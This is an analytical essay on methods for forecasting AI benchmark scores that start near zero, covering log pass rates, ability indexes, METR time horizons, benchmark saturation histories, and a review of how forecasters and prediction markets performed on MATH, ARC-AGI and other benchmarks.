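The logarithm gives more weight to progress near zero. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 0.5% of the time. If the pass rate on the harder problem rises to 5%, the average pass rate rises only from 25% to 27.5%, while the mean log pass rate rises from −3.0 to −1.8.

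A long extrapolation magnifies small errors in the fit. Suppose the largest of the small models has a mean log pass rate of −3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the mean log pass rate 30% closer to zero, a model with 1,000 times as much compute will have a typical pass rate of 36%. That pass rate would be 28% if the true figure were 25%, and 44% if it were 35%.

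Forecasting a benchmark score also requires knowing how pass rates vary between problems, because the same mean log pass rate can correspond to different scores. If every problem has a pass rate of 5%, the mean log pass rate is −3 and the score is 5%. If half the problems have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 0.5%, the mean log pass rate is still −3, but the score is 25%.

OpenAI's prediction was accurate, and it was a real test of the method because OpenAI made it in advance. But it covered only a subset of HumanEval. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore handle scores near zero but not a true zero. Sampling until a success appears, as PassUntil does, extends the method to lower scores but takes more compute.

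Later researchers mostly added training loss as an intermediate step. They first fit loss against compute in small training runs and extrapolate to the large one. They then fit scores against loss and read off the score for the predicted loss. This helps because models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, whatever their size. A common formula for the step from loss to score is

score = a·e^(cL) + b

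where L is the loss on text that the model didn't train on, and a, b and c are constants.

Near the floor, a forecast from this formula can depend on luck. Suppose b is zero and two small models score 0.5% at a loss of 3.0 and 1% at a loss of 2.8. The score then doubles each time the loss falls by 0.2, which implies 16% at a loss of 2.0. But on a 200-task benchmark, those two scores are one success and two successes. If the second model had solved only one task, the fitted curve would be flat and the forecast would be 0.5% at every loss. The formula also can't be used to predict a threshold that none of the small models has crossed. Snell and colleagues developed their fine-tuning method to try to locate such thresholds early.

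Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow such a curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable predictions. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

Lourie and colleagues judged how well a curve fitted existing results and did not predict the scores of larger models, so the remaining 61% is not the failure rate of forecasts. A noisy task might still allow a rough forecast, and scores that have followed a smooth curve might later depart from it. The study's result still means that a forecaster needs to check that the formula holds for a new benchmark, and scores at the floor provide very little data for doing so.

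Small changes in the setup also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one study but rose smoothly in another that used a different number of answer options. On the reading test BoolQ, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a set with a wider range of losses did. Measuring loss on different text could reverse which training data looked better.

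*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Commercial developers change their data between models, and they add reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. The relationship may have shifted recently at OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the company's perplexity figures have departed from their earlier trend, while two broad indexes of benchmark performance have not. The evaluator METR offers the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on the old relationship between perplexity and scores would have been wrong.

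### From scores on other benchmarks

A model that scores zero on a new benchmark usually has scores on many older ones, and these contain much information about its ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used such scores to make forecasts without training any models themselves. They collected results for about 100 public models and summarised each model's scores in a few numbers that represent its general abilities. Within a family of models, these numbers rise regularly with training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, which is why a plot of scores against compute for all models looks so messy.

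The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the ability numbers into scores on the benchmark of interest. Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves and were predictable from smaller models. They could also use simpler, non-agent tests to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a simpler version with a single ability number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model the score of each model on each benchmark as

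score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model with C = D scores 50%. This resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item.

Ho and colleagues fitted the values of C, D and a at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but overlaps in testing allow them all to be placed on the same scale. For example, if one group of models has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links the two groups. To fix the zero and the unit, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units per year.

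The ability of the best models is therefore fairly well determined, but the difficulty of a new benchmark is not. A score of 1% means only that a(D − C) = 4.6. A benchmark with a steep curve and a difficulty slightly above the model's ability can produce that score, and so can a much harder benchmark with a shallow curve.

Suppose a new benchmark has 200 tasks. The best current model has an ability of 2.70 and solves two of them. A model from six months ago solved one. Two possible curves are:

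| Time | Ability of best model | Steep curve (a = 6, D = 3.47) | Shallow curve (a = 2, D = 5.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ago | 2.43 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Now | 2.70 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| In 6 months | 2.98 | 5% | 2% |
| In 1 year | 3.25 | 21% | 3% |
| In 2 years | 3.80 | 88% | 8% |
| Score reaches 50% | – | in 17 months | in 50 months |

Both curves predict two successes for the current model. For the older model, the steep curve gives a 26% chance of exactly one success and the shallow curve gives 36%. This evidence is too weak to choose between the curves, yet their predicted dates for reaching 50% are almost three years apart. If every model has scored exactly zero, the scores narrow the forecast even less, because any sufficiently large D fits them perfectly.

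Ho and colleagues' fitting method makes little use of the limited evidence near the floor, because it minimises squared errors in the scores and the two curves differ by only 0.4 percentage points for the older model. The researchers think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who accepted those estimates would expect progress to come later than it does.

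A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming that scores will rise as steeply as they did on a similar older benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, the log-odds of the best score rose by 5.2 units in nine months. At that pace, a score of 1% would reach 50% in about eight months. The forecast then depends on which older benchmark the forecaster considers similar.

The growth of C is also uncertain. In a test on past data, Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the trend up to September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. When they fitted a line with one bend to the whole history, its slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year after April 2024. But the same procedure gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

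*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the old rate is out of date. It reports METR's finding that Anthropic has made progress on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the best models in the example also improved twice as fast, the steep curve would reach 50% in about eight months and the shallow one in about 25, so the forecast date would be earlier but no less uncertain.

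A single ability number also can't explain why some scores rise much more than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
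| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.2 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |

If a single ability determined all the scores, each gain should equal the same improvement in C multiplied by the benchmark's steepness. ExploitBench would then have to be about a hundred times as steep as LifeSciBench. More likely, GPT-6 Astra improved much more at finding and exploiting software flaws than at life science, or something else holds back scores on LifeSciBench. Ho and colleagues found milder unevenness in their data, where Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

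### From task length

METR's time horizon offers a forecast that doesn't require any scores on the new benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
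3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. The horizons have grown exponentially, so a straight line fits their logarithms. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

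To turn this into a forecast, suppose that every task on a new benchmark takes a skilled person eight hours. With a constant failure rate, a model with a horizon of T hours scores 2^(−8/T). The horizon required for a score s is therefore

T = 8 / log₂(1/s)

and each doubling of T takes 3.6 months. The last column uses a failure rate that declines during a task, with Ord's typical value of κ = 0.6:

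| Score | Horizon needed, constant failure rate | Time from 50%, constant rate | Time from 50%, declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 hours | 10 months before | 16 months before |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 6 months before | 10 months before |
| 50% | 8 hours | – | – |
| 90% | 53 hours | 10 months after | 16 months after |

With a constant failure rate, the best score on a benchmark would rise from 1% to 50% in about ten months and reach 90% ten months after that. On a benchmark of eight-hour tasks published today, a model with a 27-hour horizon would already score 81%, and the best score would reach 90% in three to four months. With the declining failure rate, the model would score 72%, and the best score would take ten months to reach 90%.

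These figures assume that the tasks resemble METR's, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also assume that the benchmark's makers measured how long tasks take humans the same way METR does, that models get a suitable harness and enough tokens, that no tasks are faulty, and that the doubling continues at the same pace.

The similarity of the tasks matters most, as ARC-AGI-2 shows. In spring 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Given that horizon, the formula predicts a score of about 97% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, which take people two or three minutes, but the actual score was 3%.

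Even among similar tasks, the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even if a benchmark's tasks are all equally long, models will solve some earlier than others, and the score will rise more gently than the constant-rate formula predicts.

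Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long the task takes humans. Difficulty was almost constant between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. His horizon estimates predicted held-out results better than the usual ones.

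The choice of tasks adds uncertainty. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that this choice often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. At the current pace, that would move a forecast of this kind by 3.6 months either way, which is tolerable. The choice of tasks can also change the estimated trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Horizon estimates fell for versions of GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the models were the same.

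Later models provide a partial test of the trend. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours early in the year, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, and the best models had reached 27 hours by November. The trend's forecast was therefore too low, but by less than one doubling. The comparison isn't exact, because the November figure comes from new and harder tasks. METR had warned in May that its old task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

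Working backwards from a near-zero score to a horizon is much less reliable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for benchmarks that publish only an overall score by finding the horizon at which the predicted average score matches the actual one. METR cautions that the result can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, which is the case when scores are near zero. A score of 1% on eight-hour tasks implies a horizon of 72 minutes with a constant failure rate but only 20 minutes with the declining one. At a score of 50%, both give eight hours.

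Horizons can also be much shorter outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. The extrapolation could still be right for benchmarks, which have clear instructions and automatic grading, but scores on a benchmark built from ordinary office work might rise much later than the table above suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the organisation's standard for employees.

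### From the history of earlier benchmarks

The crudest method, which needs no model of ability, is to collect benchmarks that started near zero, note how long each took to rise, and assume that the new one will behave similarly. The waiting times below run from the date of the early score. Many are upper limits, because they end at the first dated result above the threshold, and some system may have passed it earlier.

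| Benchmark | Early score | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% in 2020 | about 4½ years | at most 6½ years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% for o1, January 2025 | at most 20 months, with tools | not reached by September 2026 |
| AISI's expert cyber tasks | 0% until April 2025 | at most 12 months | not reached by April 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 7 months | 14 months |
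| FrontierMath Tier 4 | single digits, July 2025 | at most 12 months | at most 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | under 6 months | under 6 months, with a different harness |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of it in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had scored 83%.

All five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 reached 50% within 20 months of the early score, and four of them did so within a year. ARC-AGI-1 took far longer, but it appeared when language models were much weaker. Averaging over old benchmarks is therefore a weakness of the method, because it ignores how fast models are improving now.

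Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started higher than those on ARC-AGI-2 and have risen more slowly. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 65.0% with tools, only 1.2 points more than Fable 5. Faulty questions may partly explain the slow rise. Experts disputed roughly 15% of the official answers, and if most of those answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score below 90%. Forecasts should therefore allow for a ceiling below 100%.

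Akhtar and colleagues looked for properties that protect a benchmark from saturation. Their saturation index approaches 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best systems disappears into the noise. They related it to 14 properties of their 60 benchmarks:

- Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The share was 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant.
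- Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.
- Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.
- Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.
- Asking for written answers instead of offering options made no clear difference either.

Part of the effect of benchmark size comes from how the index is defined. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 80%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an index of 0.67 for a benchmark of 100 questions and 0.02 for one of 10,000, although the scores are identical. More questions make it easier to tell systems apart, but there is no reason to expect them to delay the rise from 1% to 90%.

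The advantage of having experts write a benchmark may also be temporary. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure. By September 2026, five models had scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to OpenAI's announcement. The study measured how closely scores clustered at the top of each leaderboard at one point in time, not how long benchmarks took to saturate after launch. Its regression explained 88% of the variation in the index but did not forecast later results.

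The greatest danger in forecasting from past benchmarks is leaving out those whose scores never rose. People remember FrontierMath and ARC-AGI because their scores rose sharply. A benchmark that stays at 2% for three years attracts few new results, and developers have little reason to mention it in their announcements. Akhtar and colleagues included benchmarks from developers' reports only if at least five reports used them, which probably excluded many whose scores stayed low.

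Suppose 100 benchmarks start near zero. Thirty reach 50% in the first year and another 20 in the second, leaving 50 still below it. A table of only the benchmarks that reached 50% would show that 60% of them took less than a year, but the true share of all 100 is 30%. Including the other 50, with a waiting time of "more than two years", corrects this. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a study ends. In OpenAI's September announcement, GPT-6 Astra was still at 37% on GeneBench Pro, 41% on AutomationBench and 42% on ExploitGym. A fair table would include benchmarks like these from launch, before anyone knew whether their scores would rise.

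## What forecasters predicted and what happened

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had released. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual best score was 50.3%.

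Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports that the first-year score was in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. They expected a first-year gain of 0.7 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.6.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and its forecasters gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50% even in 2026.

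The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google released the result on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the best score by the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' real mistake was to give almost no weight to a sudden break from the trend. A commenter on Steinhardt's review pointed out a precedent in the language benchmark LAMBADA, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

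Forecasts improved once the MATH score had risen from near zero. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the score for June 2023, and the result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares this with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on general questions. In the first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, but the best score passed 55% a year earlier. Many had apparently missed Minerva's result, which came out at about the time they were answering.

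### Markets on ARC-AGI-3

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Three of its markets asked about ARC-AGI-3 while the best official score was 1.5% or lower:

| Question | Date of price | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model reach 50% before January 2027? | 17 June 2026 | 52% | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September |
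| Will a model match the human baseline in 2026? | 1 May 2026 | 16% | 99.9% in September, later 100%, both with the Provider Adapter |
| Will OpenAI be the first lab to reach 50%? | 1 May 2026 | 32% | Yes |

The first of these, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, was a bold forecast. Traders thought it slightly more likely than not that scores would rise from 1.5% to 50%, a gain of 4.2 units of log-odds, within six and a half months. The rise took eleven weeks. However, the market had only 26 traders, and some of its prices made little sense, such as a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% within the next two weeks.

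Traders in Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* argued most about the benchmark's scoring formula. Under the launch rules, a model had to match the second-best human player on every level to reach 100% overall. One trader completed a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because extra speed on some levels didn't make up for points lost on slower ones.

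Others complained about the squared penalty for extra actions. One trader predicted that by the end of 2026 models would complete nearly all the games but score only between 4% (five times as many actions as the baseline) and 25% (twice as many). The trader was right about completion but wrong about efficiency. ARC Prize had also been wrong about efficiency, which it expected to keep setting people apart from AI.

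In April, ARC Prize changed its rules, making the baseline more lenient and raising the maximum. This altered what people were betting on after they had placed their bets. One trader sold a position against AI because the original argument for it no longer held. The creator of the 50% market was annoyed but adopted the new rules, since nobody outside ARC Prize could calculate the private scores under the old ones.

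ARC Prize estimated that the change added about half a percentage point to scores, but the effect could be much larger in the middle of the scale. If a model completes a level in as many actions as the median player, and the second-best player needed 30% fewer, the model scores 100% on that level under the new rules and 49% under the old ones. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% might therefore have been below 50% under the original rules. Its runs with the Provider Adapter would very probably still have scored above 50%, because they used about half as many actions as the median player.

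The human-baseline market should resolve YES, but its wording is open to dispute. ARC Prize announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, although its score of 99.9% was just short of the 100% that defines the baseline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%. A trader who counted only results from the Standard harness could still object to a YES resolution.

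A similar dispute arose in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*. In April, a trader pointed to a simple harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games. The market's creator worried that counting such results would reward whichever lab's model someone happened to submit with a harness first, and leaned towards counting only plain models. The dispute didn't affect the outcome, because GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in the Standard harness too. But in April, when Opus 4.6's official score was 0.5%, the 80% was a useful clue, even though it came from easier games and special software.

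### A contest that traders overestimated

ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for open-source programs on ARC-AGI-2. In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, traders bet on whether the winner would reach 50%. In a companion market, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, the average forecast at one point was a score of 41.5%, with about a one-in-four chance of 50% or more. The winning entry scored 24.03%, so the first market resolved NO.

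Progress on the benchmark itself had not been slow. In December 2025, a system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task. The contest winner spent $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025), because contest rules strictly limited computing power. Some traders seem to have confused results in the contest with results on the benchmark in general. One expected GPT-5 to push a related market up, and another asked what commercial models had to do with the contest.

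A year later, traders were too cautious about the same contest. In mid-June 2026, Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45%. The prize required an open-source program to score 85%. Faisal reports that four teams reached that score, the best with 91.25%.

### Surveys and expert panels

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people in late 2024 and early 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% when the survey opened. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

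Most of the rise happened while the survey was still open, so most participants in this almost perfect forecast were not predicting from near zero. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, which accounts for almost four fifths of the year's gain in log-odds. The leaderboard figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* show that 275 of 413 participants answered after that. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had answered a week before the announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey but underestimated it on FrontierMath.

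The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

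The experts were too pessimistic, but their error looks larger than it was because, as a commenter noted, the benchmark had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. With ten such models, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. Forecasts of the best score on such a small benchmark should therefore be somewhat higher to allow for luck.

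In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a task the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model's figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly half the recent pace. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* came closer, with a median of just under four months, compared with METR's November estimate of 3.6.

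In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. No AI system had done this before. The problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% per year. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026. This early result fits the panel's other underestimates, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

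### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of about 15 to 40 hours. The record was then just under five hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March guess.

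Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI systems had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. One of the easier five was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, models won gold medals, but all failed the sixth problem. In July 2026, several AI systems earned full marks.

By 13 August, when Cotra scored the list on Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI systems had clearly managed two of the five easier tasks, the olympiad problem and playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. They had probably managed a third, creating a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Of the five harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was close. AI systems had found proofs that seemed important enough, but several people who replied to Cotra on X doubted that the systems could explain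 their work well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Still, with four and a half months left, the count was on course to roughly match the forecasts, which imply about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones.

### What the errors have in common

Forecasts that name a particular score can be compared in log-odds. o3 was announced during the AI Digest survey, and where this changed the starting score, the figures in brackets are calculated from the new one.

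| Benchmark and deadline | Score when asked | Forecast | Result | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | 0.8 | at least 1.9 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 (0.7) | 3.5 (0.8) |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
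| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 (1.1) | 1.2 (0.5) |

On MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, forecasters expected the score to roughly double, but it rose at least fivefold. Doubling a low score is a gain of less than one unit of log-odds, even though it feels like a generous forecast. On FrontierMath, people who answered after o3 expected a gain of about the same size and were right, because the big jump had already happened.

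The surprises came from new methods. Minerva had extra mathematical training, and o3 was one of the first reasoning models. Nobody could have predicted either method from earlier benchmark scores, but forecasters could have allowed for the chance of a new method without knowing what it would be.

A median forecast can hide the chance a forecaster gives to a sudden jump. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 35% chance that a new method will raise a score from 7% to 50% within a year, and that otherwise it will reach 12%. The median forecast is 12%, which will look badly wrong if the score reaches 50%, even though the forecaster took that possibility seriously. This doesn't explain the MATH forecasters' miss, because their full distributions gave a score of 50% almost no chance. We can't tell from the median alone whether the expert panel allowed for a jump. Asking forecasters for the chance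 of a score of at least 50% avoids the problem.

Reasons for overestimates were more varied. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly to the maximum once they are on the steep part of the curve, but scores on this test stopped at 80.9%. Forecasters who predicted fast progress on one test also tended to predict it on others. Members of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

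Vague or changing rules caused trouble in many of the markets. o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost far above the limit in Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, so a trader who correctly predicted the score could still lose. Another Manifold market, *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, excluded agents but accepted a model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. A day later, the market's creator clarified that general-purpose harnesses were allowed but ones built for ARC-AGI were not. Such disputes matter most when a harness can move a score from one end of the scale to the other.

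This evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks. One model, GPT-6 Astra, decided all three ARC-AGI-3 markets, so they count as little more than one observation. People also tend to ask about benchmarks whose scores they expect to change, and to write about forecasts that failed badly. The forecasters were not typical either. The AI Digest recruited most of its participants through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters on 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with benchmarks.

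### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Few current forecasts cover benchmarks where scores are still near zero. The AI Digest's 2026 survey covers METR's doubling time and the Epoch Capabilities Index, neither of which has a floor. The median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was about 172 in March, slightly above Cotra's 169.

One market covers problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI collected them. In mid-June, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) gave a 74% chance that AI would solve a problem from the "Solid Result" category of FrontierMath: Open Problems by the end of 2026. Its creator plans to settle the question around 1 January.

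Cotra's harder tasks also remain open until 31 December. One is to play the card game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice, using only a general-purpose harness. By August, agents with software made specially for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Those 21 losses are consistent with a win rate of up to 13%, but a top player would win far more often.
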